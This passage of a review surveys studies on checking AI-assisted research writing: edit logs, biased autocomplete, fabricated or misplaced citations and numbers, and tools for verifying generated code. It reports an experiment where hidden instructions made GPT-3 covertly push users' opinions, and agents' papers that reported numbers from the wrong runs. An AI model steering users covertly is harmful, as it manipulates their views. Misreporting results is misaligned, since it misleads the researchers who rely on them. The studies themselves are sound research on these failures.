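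| Expansion | Adds text | 28% |
| Pruning | Removes text | 23% |
| Restructuring | Reworks a sentence or more in several ways | 19% |

Disclosing who wrote the abstract changed the kinds of edits made by people with a master's degree or higher, an effect that is visible in the logs but not in the edit distances. When they knew that an AI had written it, the share of restructuring fell by 16 percentage points and substitution rose by 19. When they knew that a human had written it, restructuring rose by 11 points and substitution fell by 18. People with less education showed no clear pattern.

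In interviews after the trial, six authors gave the impression that knowing whether a person or an AI had written an abstract encouraged restructuring. The logs showed this effect for human abstracts, but the more educated authors, at least, restructured AI abstracts less when they knew the source. This is a good reason to record what people do as well as ask them about it.

Da Silva and colleagues attribute the shift to stigma, arguing that educated people don't want to engage deeply with AI text. A simpler possible explanation is that people think models organize text well but choose words badly, so they replace words and leave the structure alone. The logs can't show which explanation is right. In either case, an author who only replaces words leaves the order and emphasis to the AI.

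The team also scored the abstracts on 25 automatic measures of style. Before editing, AI abstracts made it clearer who did what and used simpler sentence structures, while human abstracts connected their sentences better. These differences remained after editing. The passages that scored worst improved most and the best ones got worse, but some of that would happen anyway, because a passage with an unusually high or low score tends to score closer to average after almost any change.

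Da Silva and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 to improve the stretches of text that people had changed in 200 bursts of editing. The models often changed the surrounding text too. Instructions to keep to the human editor's scope reduced this but didn't eliminate it. An author who asks a model to improve a phrase may therefore have to check the whole sentence for changes.

Even a complete log doesn't record what an author does during a pause. Half of the bursts followed a pause of at least 34 seconds, which is long enough to compare a sentence with the excerpt, but the author may have been doing something else.

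### Whether drafts steer authors

The cases so far involve an author who edits the draft to match her own view of what the text should say. The assistant's text might also change that view. If it does, light editing could reflect real agreement that the assistant helped to produce.

*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) reports the experiment that started this line of research. The researchers asked 1,506 people to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. One group wrote without an assistant. Two other groups saw inline suggestions from GPT-3, which had hidden instructions to argue that social media is good in one group and bad in the other. When someone argued against the assigned view, another hidden instruction, inserted just before their last sentence, steered the suggestions back towards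 it.

People whose AI assistant suggested text favoring social media were about twice as likely to argue that social media is good as people without an assistant, and suggestions critical of social media had a similar effect in the other direction. Convenience explains part of the effect, since it was largest among people who finished quickly. But the effect also appeared among those who took four to six minutes, and participants wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggested text.

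People's opinions also shifted, though less. In a survey afterwards, 45% of people who used the favorable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those without an assistant. The effect was about a fifth of a standard deviation in each direction. Few people noticed the slant. The assistant's suggestions seemed unbalanced to 10% of people whose views it supported and 30% of those whose views it contradicted.

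Jakesch and colleagues think writing an opinion down may itself change what people believe, since people partly infer their views from their own behavior. They doubt that the suggestions simply persuaded people with good arguments, because the slant appeared from the first sentence instead of building up.

The team later found a similar effect on a different topic, according to AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023). Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2024), in *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, then ran two preregistered experiments (with plans fixed publicly in advance) with 2,582 people. People's writing and survey answers both moved towards the AI's position, and most people were unaware of the bias. The study appeared in the journal Science Advances in March 2026.

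Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that biased suggestions changed people's opinions more than ready-made arguments did, which fits the idea that taking part in the writing contributes to the shift. It also reports that warning people about the bias, before or after they wrote, didn't prevent the shift. A label on AI text may therefore do little to protect an author from the text's slant, much as the AI label in the abstract trial didn't make authors edit more.

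These replications come largely from the same group of researchers, so an independent one would be valuable. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* lists standardized testing, the death penalty and voting rights for felons as topics. Participants gave opinions on these issues and didn't interpret their own data, so applying the results to scientific claims is a guess.

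The effect may be smaller in science because researchers have data that can contradict a suggestion and have usually thought about their results for months. In the social-media experiment, people accepted fewer suggestions when the assistant opposed their view. But a researcher may have no settled view of an unexpected result, such as a fall in blood pressure that appears only at the second visit. If the draft reads "the drug reduces blood pressure" when the data support only "the drug may reduce blood pressure", both sentences fit the numbers in her table, and the stronger one is more pleasant to agree with.

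An author could write her main conclusion in a sentence or two before she opens the assistant's draft. None of these experiments tested this, so it may not stop her view from changing, but she would at least have a record of what she thought beforehand.

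## Checking claims, citations and numbers in generated text

A researcher can check a draft's claims about her own study against her data, but she has to look up most of its claims about other people's work.

### Three ways a cited sentence can fail

Suppose an assistant has written this sentence for a review of treatments:

> Drug X cut relapse by 40% in two trials (refs. 7 and 9).

The sentence is short, but it makes at least five claims:

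1. References 7 and 9 exist.
2. Both report a trial of drug X.
3. In both trials, patients on the drug relapsed less often.
4. The drug caused the difference.
5. The reduction was 40% each time.

Suppose reference 7 supports all of this. In that trial, 50% of patients on placebo relapsed, compared with 30% of those on the drug, a fall of 20 percentage points, or 40% of the risk on placebo. The problem is with reference 9 and could take three forms.

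| What is wrong with reference 9 | Check that finds it | Check that misses it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever published it | Looking it up in a database of publications | Reading the sentence carefully |
| It is a real trial of drug X, but it measured sleep | Reading the relevant passage | Looking it up in a database |
| It says 40%, but that is the share of placebo patients who relapsed | Reading what the number describes | Searching the paper for "40%" |

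In the last case, if 34% of patients on the drug relapsed, the true reduction was 6 percentage points from 40%, or 15% in relative terms. The check that finds one failure in the table misses the next one down, and each failure takes longer to find than the one above it.

### References that do not exist

Language models invent references with believable titles, authors and journals. *CheckIfExist* (Abbonato, 2026) cites estimates that models invent 6% to over 30% of the references they give, depending on the model, the prompt and the field.

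Far fewer invented citations seem to reach published papers. According to Abbonato, an analysis of more than 4,000 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a large machine-learning conference, found over 100 in at least 53 papers, or about 1.3% of the total. Another search found 50 in papers under review at ICLR, a similar conference. These counts need some caution. *CiteAudit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) cites GPTZero, which sells detection software, for the ICLR finding. The NeurIPS count also includes real papers with altered details, such as a guessed first name in place of an initial. Audits from before chatbots found at least one inaccuracy in 25% to 54% of references, so a wrong detail is weak evidence that a model wrote the reference.

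Checking whether a reference exists is easy to automate. Abbonato's free tool removes the formatting from a pasted reference and searches CrossRef, a registry of over 140 million works. It compares titles using the edit distance described earlier:

similarity = 1 − edit distance / length of the longer title.

If the match scores below 70 out of 100, or a detail doesn't match, the tool searches two more databases and compares their author lists. Wrong authors lower the score, because invented references often combine parts of several real ones. A reference with the correct title but only half of the real authors gets 100 − 0.5 × 50 = 75, before further penalties.

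Abbonato gives no error rates for the tool, but Shi and colleagues tested several other checkers. They collected 2,889 correct references and 467 faulty ones from real manuscripts and scholarly websites. A reference counted as fake if the paper didn't exist or if its title, authors, venue, year or identifier didn't match the record. Their own system extracts these details, searches the web for the paper, and consults Google Scholar and similar sources only if doubt remains.

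| | Fake references caught | Real references wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues' system | 95% | 5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 75% | 14% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75% | 26% |
| GPTZero | 72% | 47% |
| GPT-5.2 | 78% | 48% |

About 14% of the references in this test were fake, which is probably far more than in an ordinary bibliography. If 10 in 1,000 references were fake, the best system would catch nine or ten of them and also flag about 51 real ones, so five out of six flags would be false alarms. The system would still be useful, because someone would have to look up 61 references instead of 1,000. GPTZero would catch about seven of the fakes and flag 465 real references. A raw count of such flags is a very poor measure of how many references are fake unless a person has confirmed each one.

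Shi and colleagues built both the winning system and the test, so an independent comparison would be useful. They also tested the checkers on clean references from databases, some of which they had deliberately altered. GPT-5.2 wrongly flagged none of the 3,586 real references in that set, but almost half of the real references from manuscripts. This difference in false alarms contradicts their statement that the models behaved consistently across the two tests. A checker that does well on clean data may therefore be of little use on a real reference list.

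### Real references that do not support the claim

A database search can confirm that a cited paper exists, but it won't catch a real paper cited for a claim it doesn't support, such as a trial about sleep cited as evidence about relapse. The available rate for this failure comes from a 2023 audit of commercial AI search engines by Liu and others, cited in *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026). In that audit, the citations fully supported only about half of the generated sentences. The audit is old, so today's rate could be quite different.

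Someone has to read the source to find this failure, and with an ordinary citation they have to search the whole paper. A provenance link makes checking easier by connecting a generated statement to the passage it is based on. CoWriter links whole claims to short passages, and *Traceable Text* (2024) describes links for single phrases in an AI-written summary. In the drug sentence, "relapse" and "40%" would each have their own link. A reader who followed "40%" to reference 9 would see the placebo group's results and could spot the mistake.

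In the usability study, some people started from the summary and followed its links to the source, while others read the source first and used the links to navigate it. The study used one kind of source text and a narrow kind of question. It measured whether readers could find and reconcile information, not whether they learned more or found the reading less tiring.

Kambhamettu, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution Gradients*, went further and turned each citation into a series of small steps. A reader checking the drug sentence would proceed as follows:

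1. She clicks the sentence, and the system splits it into separate claims.
2. She selects a claim and sees bars that count the excerpts supporting and contradicting it. The bars also separate a source's own evidence from evidence that it cites from elsewhere.
3. She clicks a bar to read the excerpts.
4. She opens an excerpt in the original PDF, where the passage is highlighted beside a generated explanation of how it bears on the claim.
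5. If the excerpt cites another paper, she can expand it to see passages from that paper.

The last step helps when reference 9 is a review that cites the actual trial. The system also looks for evidence in every paper the answer cites, so it may find a source cited elsewhere in the answer that contradicts the sentence being checked.

In the lab study, 15 students, mostly doctoral or medical, spent ten minutes checking one claim with this system and ten minutes on another with ChatDOC, a chatbot loaded with the same papers. Afterwards they rewrote each claim from memory to fit the evidence. A PhD student who didn't know which tool they had used graded the rewritten claims.

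| | Chatbot | Attribution Gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Rewritten claim: overall grade | 2.87 | 4.00 |
| Rewritten claim: factual correctness | 3.07 | 4.13 |
| Rewritten claim: amount of evidence | 2.60 | 3.33 |
| Evidence correctly recognized later | 17% | 51% |

The gains in overall grade and correctness remained statistically significant after a correction for testing several measures, but the gain in the amount of evidence could be due to chance (p = 0.09). The memory result is less convincing than it looks because, as Kambhamettu and colleagues acknowledge, they chose the test items from what their own system displayed, so users of the chatbot were less likely to have seen them.

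The better rewrites are good evidence that people understood the sources better, though only one person graded them. The study doesn't show how many errors people would catch in a draft, or whether they would save time, since everyone had the same ten minutes. Participants also answered a multiple-choice question about how strongly the evidence supported the claim. This question had a correct answer and would have been the most direct test of their judgment, but the paper doesn't report the results. The researchers also didn't measure whether people trusted the right claims. One participant felt more confident citing papers after reading more of them, and another said that scrolling through the chatbot's answers "funneled me into agreement".

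The bars could do the same. A second PhD student examined all 113 excerpts that participants might have seen and agreed with the system on only 73.5% of those it had labeled as supporting. Nearly all the others were on the topic but contained no specific evidence. If a bar shows 20 supporting excerpts, about five of them may support nothing, and a reader who looks only at the length of the bar will think the claim is safer than it is. (The few excerpts labeled as contradicting were all correct.)

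This was also close to the best case. The researchers found some of the papers by hand, and they say the system is too slow for existing search engines. The system searches only the papers that the answer cites, so if a third trial of drug X found no effect and the assistant left it out, none of the five steps would find it.

### Real numbers in the wrong place

A number can be wrong even when it appears in the right paper or file. Alfaqeeh and colleagues studied this in papers from a benchmark in which nine AI agents each worked on 15 research problems, running the experiments and writing up the results on their own. The agents' files were public, so the researchers could try to trace each reported number to the run that produced it.

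In a manual check of 211 reported results from 18 submissions, 158 matched the value in the files for the quantity the paper described. Another 47 values were in the files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run. The remaining six had no source in the files, but they weren't necessarily invented, since an agent may have calculated a value and not saved it.

So 47 of the 53 unsupported numbers, or 89%, were real numbers in the wrong place. The share falls to 81% after adjusting for how the researchers picked the sample. The same adjustment suggests that between 23% and 31% of all the reported results lacked support, so misplaced numbers probably made up a fifth to a quarter of the total. These are some of the mistakes:

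- One paper gave the accuracy of its new method as 0.9992, which was the result for the method it was meant to beat.
- Another reported an average over three runs that was really the value from a single run.
- A third reported a multiplier of 1.57, but the only match in the files was a line recording that a step took 1.57 seconds.

An automatic checker could trace 76% of the numbers in papers by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to a source and 63% for another OpenAI model, but only 8% to 17% for each of the other seven agents. These shares are minimums because the checker misses many numbers that do have a source. The sample is small, and no person worked on these papers, so the figures may not apply to an author who uses an agent for part of an analysis.

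The obvious automatic test is to see whether the number appears anywhere in the files. In this study, that test accepted 87% to 95% of the unsupported numbers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues' checker therefore also compares the words around the number in the paper with the labels and file names around it in the results:

score = shared words / √(all distinct words × words around the claim).

Suppose the claim has 16 relevant words around it. If all four words of a result's label are among them, the score is 4/√(16 × 16) = 0.25. If only one is, the score is 1/√(19 × 16), or about 0.06. The checker requires a score of at least 0.12. It then repeats the search with ten slightly different values, such as 0.4573 and 0.4593 for a reported 0.4583, and certifies the number only if the reported value scores higher than all of them. This guards against chance matches in a file full of similar numbers.

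Of the 85 numbers the checker certified, 78 were correct, but it certified only about a third of the numbers that could be traced. Most of the uncertified numbers also had a source (57% in one sample and 72% in the other), so a missing certificate isn't evidence of a mistake. A language model, Claude Opus 5.5, recognized nearly all the traceable numbers from the same evidence, but it also accepted 19 of the 47 misplaced ones. Of the 52 numbers that both methods accepted, 51 were correct. An author could accept those numbers and spend her time checking the rest.

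Errors can also enter the numbers when a researcher extracts data from published papers. *Using a Human-AI Teaming Approach to Create and Curate Scientific Datasets* (Bölücü, Irons and colleagues, 2026) describes SCILIRE, a tool for compiling tables from hundreds of papers. The researcher uploads the papers and names the columns she wants. She tries the tool on up to ten papers at a time and corrects the table, and the tool uses her corrections as examples for later papers. When she is satisfied, she runs it on the rest.

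For each table cell, SCILIRE shows how closely the value matches text in the source. It can also display the three paragraphs most likely to support the value, with matching words in bold. The first check has the same weakness as the obvious test above, because "40%" in the relapse-reduction column would match the placebo figure perfectly. The paragraphs are more useful because they show what the number describes.

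Bölücü and colleagues report four case studies with scientists building their own datasets. The table compares the first trial round with the last.

| | Values edited | Minutes per paper |
|---|---|---|
| Agriculture | 30% → 20% | 6 → 7 |
| Environmental studies | 35% → 3% | 13 → 3 |
| Biochemistry | 7% → 5% | 11 → 3 |
| Medical manufacturing | 12% → 25% | 6 → 9 |

Edits fell in three of the four cases and time in only two, although the paper reports that both fell in three. Average checking time declined over the first 20 papers (p < 0.025), perhaps because the output improved or because people checked it less closely. Nobody counted the remaining errors. In an exact-match test on 18 existing datasets, examples raised SCILIRE's average score from 16 to 22 out of 100. Exact matching penalizes harmless differences in wording, but with scores this low, the tables clearly need checking. The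 scientists seemed to know this, since they weren't willing to trust fully automatic output. One still estimated that SCILIRE would cut a job of two or three months to one month.

### Deciding what to check

All these checks require someone to pick out a claim first. When an assistant edits a long text, it may add a new fact among many grammar fixes, and the author has to notice the fact before checking it. *Beyond the Chat* (Laban, Vig and colleagues, 2023) found that this is a real danger. In its first study, people edited 200 emails with and without AI tools, and 28% of the edited emails contained minor factual errors and 12% major ones.

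Their editor, InkSync, displays each suggested edit in the document and deals with new facts in three stages:

1. Warn: the editor marks any suggestion that would add new information.
2. Verify: before accepting a marked edit, the author can ask for a list of search queries, which open in an ordinary search engine. She decides what to search for and whether the edit is accurate.
3. Audit: the editor keeps a record of text that came from the model, so that a second person can check whatever remains in the finished document.

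In a second study, people accepted 44% fewer inaccurate edits with the verification step, and auditing identified up to 73% of inaccurate edits. Most participants found the warnings useful for deciding what to verify. If 100 inaccurate edits would otherwise have got through, verification would leave 56, and an audit that found 73% of those would leave about 15. That estimate is optimistic, because errors one person has missed are probably harder for the next to spot.

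The participants were customizing sales emails, where an author can check a fact about a company with a quick search. Checking a claim about a trial takes longer, so researchers might skip it more often. But the audit suits scientific papers well, because a co-author could review the generated passages without guessing which ones they are.

The model that suggests an edit also labels whether it adds information. This is a weakness for scientific text, because the author gets no warning if the model labels a changed exclusion rule as a rewording. *From Binary Groundedness to Support Relations* (Sarkar, Poelitz and Kewenig, 2026) cites earlier design advice that a language model shouldn't audit itself.

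### Different kinds of support

The checks so far treat a claim as either supported or unsupported, which Sarkar and colleagues argue is too crude. They gave four commercial systems a company report that put one quarter's total revenue at $847.2 million, then asked about revenue in that quarter. One system repeated the figure, one included the surrounding words, one rounded it, and one called it "revenue", which assumes that the user meant total revenue. All four answers were supported, but some needed more checking than others. If someone asks whether the company is doing well, no passage can settle the question, because the answer depends on what counts as doing well.

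The trial in reference 7 could support several sentences in the same way:

| Generated sentence | What it adds to the source |
|---|---|
| Half the patients on placebo and 30% of those on drug X relapsed. | Nothing |
| Relapse was 40% less common with drug X. | Arithmetic |
| Drug X cut relapse by 40%. | Arithmetic, and the assumption that the drug caused the difference |
| Drug X works well. | A judgment about how large an effect has to be |

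A generated statement may quote its source, paraphrase it, deduce something from it, or make an inference that depends on further assumptions. A link to the right passage would look the same in all four cases. It shows readers where the evidence is, but it may also reassure them that an inference is as safe as a quotation. Sarkar and colleagues propose labels that tell readers which of the four they are reading. Nobody has tested whether readers would understand such labels, or whether people and models could apply them consistently. The hardest category is inference that depends on further assumptions, since almost any inference depends on something the source leaves unsaid.

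Without waiting for the labels, an author can replace "cut relapse by 40%" with the two percentages from the trial. This takes a few more words but lets a co-author check the sentence against one line of the source.

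## Checking generated code in research

An author can check a claim about another paper against the paper itself, but generated analysis code usually has no such source, so the researcher has to decide what would show that the code is right.

### What scientists say they do

*How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty, 2026) analyzes 527 written accounts from a survey of researchers who program. Nearly all of them worked in the United States, mostly at universities. In July and August 2025, each described one recent task they had used an AI tool for and explained how they decided whether its output was acceptable. The most common tasks were preparing data, drawing plots and debugging. The table shows the checks mentioned in the 506 accounts clear enough to classify, some of which mentioned more than one.

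| How the researcher judged the output | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Ran the code | 52.8% |
| Inspected the output | 22.5% |
| Read the code | 19.4% |
| Looked at a plot | 16.2% |
| Relied on knowledge of the field or intuition | 11.1% |
| Consulted documentation or another reference | 8.9% |
| Compared the output with a known or earlier result | 7.5% |
| Ran automated tests | 2.8% |
| Asked the AI to explain its code | 2.8% |
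| Had another person review it | 2.0% |

The figure for automated tests is surprisingly low, given that 28.7% of the same researchers said they regularly used unit tests, which are small automatic checks of individual functions. It is low partly because O'Brien and colleagues counted "I tested it" as running the code unless the researcher clearly described a set of tests. Researchers may also see no point in writing tests for a short script they plan to use once.

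These accounts come from memory, and nobody observed the work. O'Brien and colleagues describe their counts as lower bounds because people may have left out checks they made. But they also say that some people may have exaggerated their diligence, so the counts could be too high. One researcher admitted to reading less of the code as a project grew and relying more on "just running the code and seeing what happens".

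How much people checked depended on the task. Running the code was the only check in 31 of the 88 debugging accounts, but in just 7 of the 59 accounts about mathematical or scientific computing. Rerunning the code shows whether an error message has gone, though the fix may have changed something else. Looking at a plot may be enough if the AI only changed the colors, but not if it also filtered the data.

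Researchers also rated, from 1 to 5, how confident they were that they could evaluate the output. The checks they mentioned didn't reliably predict these ratings. People who said they had read the code averaged 4.27 and the others 4.09, but this difference could be due to chance after accounting for all the comparisons. The number of different checks people mentioned had no detectable relationship with confidence either. Confidence correlated more clearly with people's trust in the tool (0.33) and in their own ability to do the task without it (0.30).

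Short written answers are a crude measure of what people did, so O'Brien and colleagues could have missed a real link between checking and confidence. They also didn't see the code, so they can't say whether the confident researchers were wrong. But when a colleague says she is sure about a script, that isn't much evidence that she checked it, which is consistent with the high confidence of programmers who missed silent defects.

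O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the important difference between checks is whether they bring in something from outside the exchange between the person and the AI. Running the code, looking at the output and asking the same AI for an explanation all stay within that exchange. Outside sources, such as references, earlier results, hand calculations and colleagues, came up 99 times in total, so at most a fifth of the accounts mentioned any of them.

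### Why running the code is weak evidence

Suppose the researcher with the blood-pressure data also has a symptom score for each of her 100 patients. Ninety patients score 50 and ten score 70, so the mean is 52. She asks an assistant to add each patient's clinic from a second table. The code uses a join, an operation that matches the rows of two tables, here by patient number.

The ten patients with high scores changed clinics during the study, so each has two rows in the clinic table. Because a join produces one row for every match, these patients now appear twice.

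| | Correct table | After the faulty join |
|---|---|---|
| Rows with a score of 50 | 90 | 90 |
| Rows with a score of 70 | 10 | 20 |
| Total rows | 100 | 110 |
| Mean score | 52.0 | 53.6 |
| 95% confidence interval | 50.8 to 53.2 | 52.2 to 55.1 |

The code runs without an error message. A plot of the scores looks normal, with a tall bar at 50 and a short one at 70, and a mean of 53.6 is as believable as the correct mean of 52. The confidence interval doesn't help her find the mistake either, because it is calculated as if the 110 rows were 110 different patients, and it excludes the correct mean.

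She knows that the study has 100 patients, so counting the rows reveals the problem in a few seconds. Counting rows wouldn't reveal it if the join had also dropped ten patients who weren't in the clinic table, because she would have 100 rows again. Counting the distinct patient IDs would then show that only 90 patients were left.

### From checking the procedure to checking the data

In *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?*, Gu, Shang and colleagues (2023) watched 22 data analysts at a large software company check an AI's work. The analysts could read the AI's explanation and code, and sort and filter the original data, the intermediate tables and the result. In one task, the AI had to find how many items bought in November had been returned. It added up all the units returned, when it should have counted the different products.

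The analysts carried out 52 checks, 39 of them on analyses that contained an error. They began 41 of the checks with the procedure, asking what the AI had done. They often turned to the data, asking whether it made sense, after noticing something odd. On 31 occasions, an analyst suspected a problem but had not yet confirmed it. On 17 of these, the analyst turned to the data next, and on 13 of those 17, the analyst had been following the procedure until then.

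It is sensible to check the data when something looks suspicious, but the faulty join looks ordinary. The code joins on patient number, which is correct if every patient has one row in the clinic table. The researcher should therefore count the rows after every join, even when nothing looks odd.

Many of the useful checks were quick comparisons with something the analyst already knew. One analyst thought 2,800 flights in a day sounded like too many. Another saw *Jurassic World* in a list of Bollywood films. A third checked whether a column of percentages added up to 100.

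An expected result is much less useful for checking code if it comes from the AI. One analyst looked through the data on returned items but relied on the AI's explanation and code to work out what the count should be. The result matched, so the analyst accepted it, although it was wrong.

Another analyst did compare the number of rows in a merged table with a quick mental estimate, and thought they didn't match. But the analysis was correct, because it merged lists of actors and directors, and a film with several actors can take up several rows. A surprising row count is therefore a reason to look more closely, but only someone who knows what a row stands for can tell whether it is wrong.

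Gu and colleagues wanted to describe how analysts check generated code, so their study doesn't show which approach finds the most errors. The analysts were also reviewing unfamiliar data for an imaginary intern. A researcher working with her own data should have a better idea of what to expect, though she may also be more eager to believe the result.

### Editable steps and assumptions

Several designs from 2023 and 2024 are meant to make these checks easier. Their error rates are out of date because they come from old models, but newer tools such as Plan Mode for Excel still use similar ideas.

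Kazemitabaar, Grossman and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition*, first watched 15 people analyze data with ChatGPT. Of the 301 prompts they wrote, 36 corrected an assumption that the AI had made. The team then built two tools that display the assumptions and let people edit them:

- Stepwise works on one small step at a time. It lists the assumptions behind the step, and once the user has edited or approved them, it writes and runs the code and proposes the next step.
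- Phasewise treats the whole task at once. It lists assumptions about every relevant column of the data, turns them into a plan, and then turns the plan into code.

For the faulty join, either tool might list the assumption that each patient has one clinic. The researcher would know at once that this is false, even if she couldn't have spotted the problem in the code. But the model may not list the assumption if nothing suggests it could be wrong.

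In the experiment, 18 people who knew Python well did two tasks with each tool and two with a chat-based version. The researchers chose tasks that the AI had failed in all ten trial runs, so every analysis needed correcting. They told participants that they were responsible for finding the mistakes. When a participant said a task was finished, the experimenter checked the result and gave at most two hints if errors remained.

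| | Chat | Stepwise | Phasewise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks attempted | 36 | 36 | 36 |
| Declared finished with an error left | 13 | 8 | 10 |
| Not completed, even with hints | 1 | 4 | 2 |

Participants felt more in control with Stepwise (p = 0.001) and Phasewise (p = 0.004) than with chat, and they found the results easier to verify. The number of tasks they declared finished too early didn't differ significantly between the three versions (p = 0.61). A drop from 13 to 8 would be useful, but in a study of this size it could be due to chance. The high completion rate (101 of 108 tasks) is weak evidence of how well the tools work, because hints pointed out the mistakes participants had missed.

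People can evidently feel more in control without clearly catching more errors. Kazemitabaar and colleagues acknowledge that they measured perceived control and have yet to measure actual control. Something other than the assumptions may have made people feel more in control, because the chat version also didn't let them edit the code directly, which many found frustrating, or ask side questions about it.

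Both tools also regenerated everything after a corrected step, discarding any later edits the user had made. Some participants therefore avoided correcting early steps, even though a wrong assumption about the data is best corrected early. One participant wanted the tool to mark later parts that no longer fitted instead of replacing them.

### Live values

With most programming tools, a person who wants to see a value partway through a program has to add a print command and run the program again. Live programming displays these values beside each line of code and updates them after every edit. In the researcher's script, the display beside the join could show that the table has 110 rows.

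In *Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming*, Ferdowsi, Huang and colleagues (2023) gave 17 people two programming tasks, with five AI suggestions for each and ten minutes to choose and correct one. Eight people saw live values from the code, and nine had to run it themselves. One task was to find the most common pair of letters in a text and settle ties alphabetically, and none of the five suggestions did this correctly. The other was to calculate statistics from a table of dogs, and two of the suggestions were correct.

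All six failures to judge the suggestions occurred in the group without live values. Three people accepted a program that settled ties wrongly, and three ran out of time before working out which suggestions for the dog table were right. On each task alone, three of the nine people without live values failed and none of the eight with them did, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.206).

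The result looks stronger if we count people instead of tasks. One person failed both tasks, so five of the nine people without live values failed at least once, while none of the eight with live values did. The same statistical test then gives p = 0.03. But this count combines two different kinds of failure, and the analysis was chosen after the results were known, so it is only a good reason to run a larger study.

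People's behavior during the task makes the benefit more believable. Five of the eight people with live values discovered the problem with ties by noticing that several pairs of letters had the same count. In the other group, only one person found it from intermediate values. Another person in that group chose a suggestion partly because of a comment stating that the code settled ties alphabetically, which it did not.

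Live values also made the dog table task less mentally demanding, and people who had them spent 14% of their time in the suggestion panel, compared with 30% for those without them. Live values didn't make the letter task easier, perhaps because people who found its error then had to fix it.

Ferdowsi and colleagues point out that the display needs a complete program and small example inputs. A short example the researcher makes up may not include a patient who changed clinics. Every value would then look right, but the join would still duplicate ten patients when she ran it on the full data.

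### Highlighting uncertain code

Reading a long script would take less time if the assistant marked the parts most likely to be wrong. Language models seem to make this convenient. They write code in small pieces called tokens, each with a generation probability (how likely the model was to choose it given the text around it), and an editor can highlight the tokens with the lowest probabilities.

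*Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) compared two ways of highlighting generated code with no highlighting, in a study of 30 programmers. Highlighting tokens by their generation probability was no better than having no highlights. Highlighting the tokens that programmers were most likely to change helped them finish faster and make more targeted changes.

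A low generation probability can mean that there are many good choices. If a model could call a table `merged`, `combined`, `patients` or any of a dozen other names, each name has a low probability even though none is wrong. The model may assign a very high probability to joining on patient number, because most scripts do that. The highlight would draw the researcher's eye to the harmless name and away from the mistaken join. In an example from the study, a program had 1 where it needed −1, but the low-probability highlight fell on the function's name.

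To make the better highlights, the researchers gave each faulty program to six other programmers, asked them to correct it, and recorded which tokens they changed. The 30 participants then worked on the same programs, so the highlights were close to an answer key. The result shows that highlights help when they point to the right place, but an assistant that has just written a new script has no such corrections to draw on. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that a more general version could learn from the edits programmers make in everyday work.

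Even good predictions of which tokens someone will change or delete can miss an omission. The researcher could fix her join by adding a line before it that keeps one clinic per patient. This could leave every existing token unchanged, so the highlights might mark nothing.

### Tests that ask what the user meant

A test gives a program an input and specifies the expected output. Programmers usually write tests to check whether code works, but a test can also show whether the assistant has understood the request. *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation* (Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, 2024) describes TiCoder, a tool that generates several programs and several tests from the same request. The user then says whether a test is right, and TiCoder discards the programs that conflict with the answer.

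In one example, a function should accept a text only if it consists of two groups of lowercase letters joined by one underscore. The model writes three programs and three tests. Only program C is correct. Each test requires the function to accept a particular text.

| The function should accept | Program A | Program B | Program C | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A text that starts with a capital | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects | No |
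| Three groups, such as aa_bb_cc | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects | No |
| Two groups, such as aa_bb | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts | Yes |

To save the user's time, TiCoder asks first about the tests that best divide the programs:

score = programs in the smaller group / programs in the larger group.

The test with the capital and the test with three groups both score 1/2. The last test scores 0 because all three programs pass it, so the answer wouldn't eliminate any of them. If the user says no to the test with three groups, TiCoder discards A and B, leaving the correct program. If every test divides the remaining programs evenly, each answer halves their number, so three questions could reduce eight programs to one.

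Fifteen programmers each did three short tasks, choosing the correct program from a set or saying that none was correct. On one task they saw all five suggestions at once, on another they first judged two tests as right or wrong, and on the third they first supplied the expected outputs for two tests.

| | No tests | Judged the tests | Supplied the outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct choices | 40% | 84% | 64% |
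| Cognitive load (out of 100) | 45 | 28 | 30 |

Judging the tests improved people's choices (p = 0.001). Supplying the outputs may have helped too, but that difference wasn't statistically significant. Some improvement was inevitable, because correct answers left three or four programs instead of five. A person guessing would then be right at most a third of the time, compared with a fifth before, so having fewer programs to choose from can't explain most of the gain. Answering the questions didn't significantly change how long people took.

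People found it harder to supply an answer than to recognize one. In one task, the function had to find the smallest whole number, starting from 0, that was missing from a list. For the list 1, 2, 4, 6, the answer is 0. Everyone who saw a test with the answer 0 agreed with it, but half of those who had to supply the answer said 3. Fakhoury and colleagues point out that people might also have accepted a test that wrongly gave the answer as 3.

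A wrong answer from the user makes TiCoder throw away the correct program, so Fakhoury and colleagues recommend letting people skip a question. In their simulations on two sets of standard programming problems, up to five answers raised the share of correct first suggestions by an average of about 46 percentage points. But those answers were always right because they came from a known correct solution. *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (2022), which presented the first version of the method, also evaluated it by simulation and left a study with real users for later.

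### Tests by the model that wrote the code

Most researchers in O'Brien and colleagues' survey used chatbots, but coding agents can also write and run their own tests, often while producing far more code than a person would read. O'Brien and colleagues expect that scientists who use agents will spend less time inventing checks and more time judging whether the agent's checks are suitable.

An agent's tests are good at catching slips, such as a misspelled column name or a function that fails on an empty table. They are less likely to catch a misunderstanding, because the agent may repeat it when writing the tests. If the agent writes a join that assumes each patient has one clinic, it will probably test the join on a table where that is true. The test will pass, and the agent will accurately report that it passed, even though the join may be wrong for the real data.

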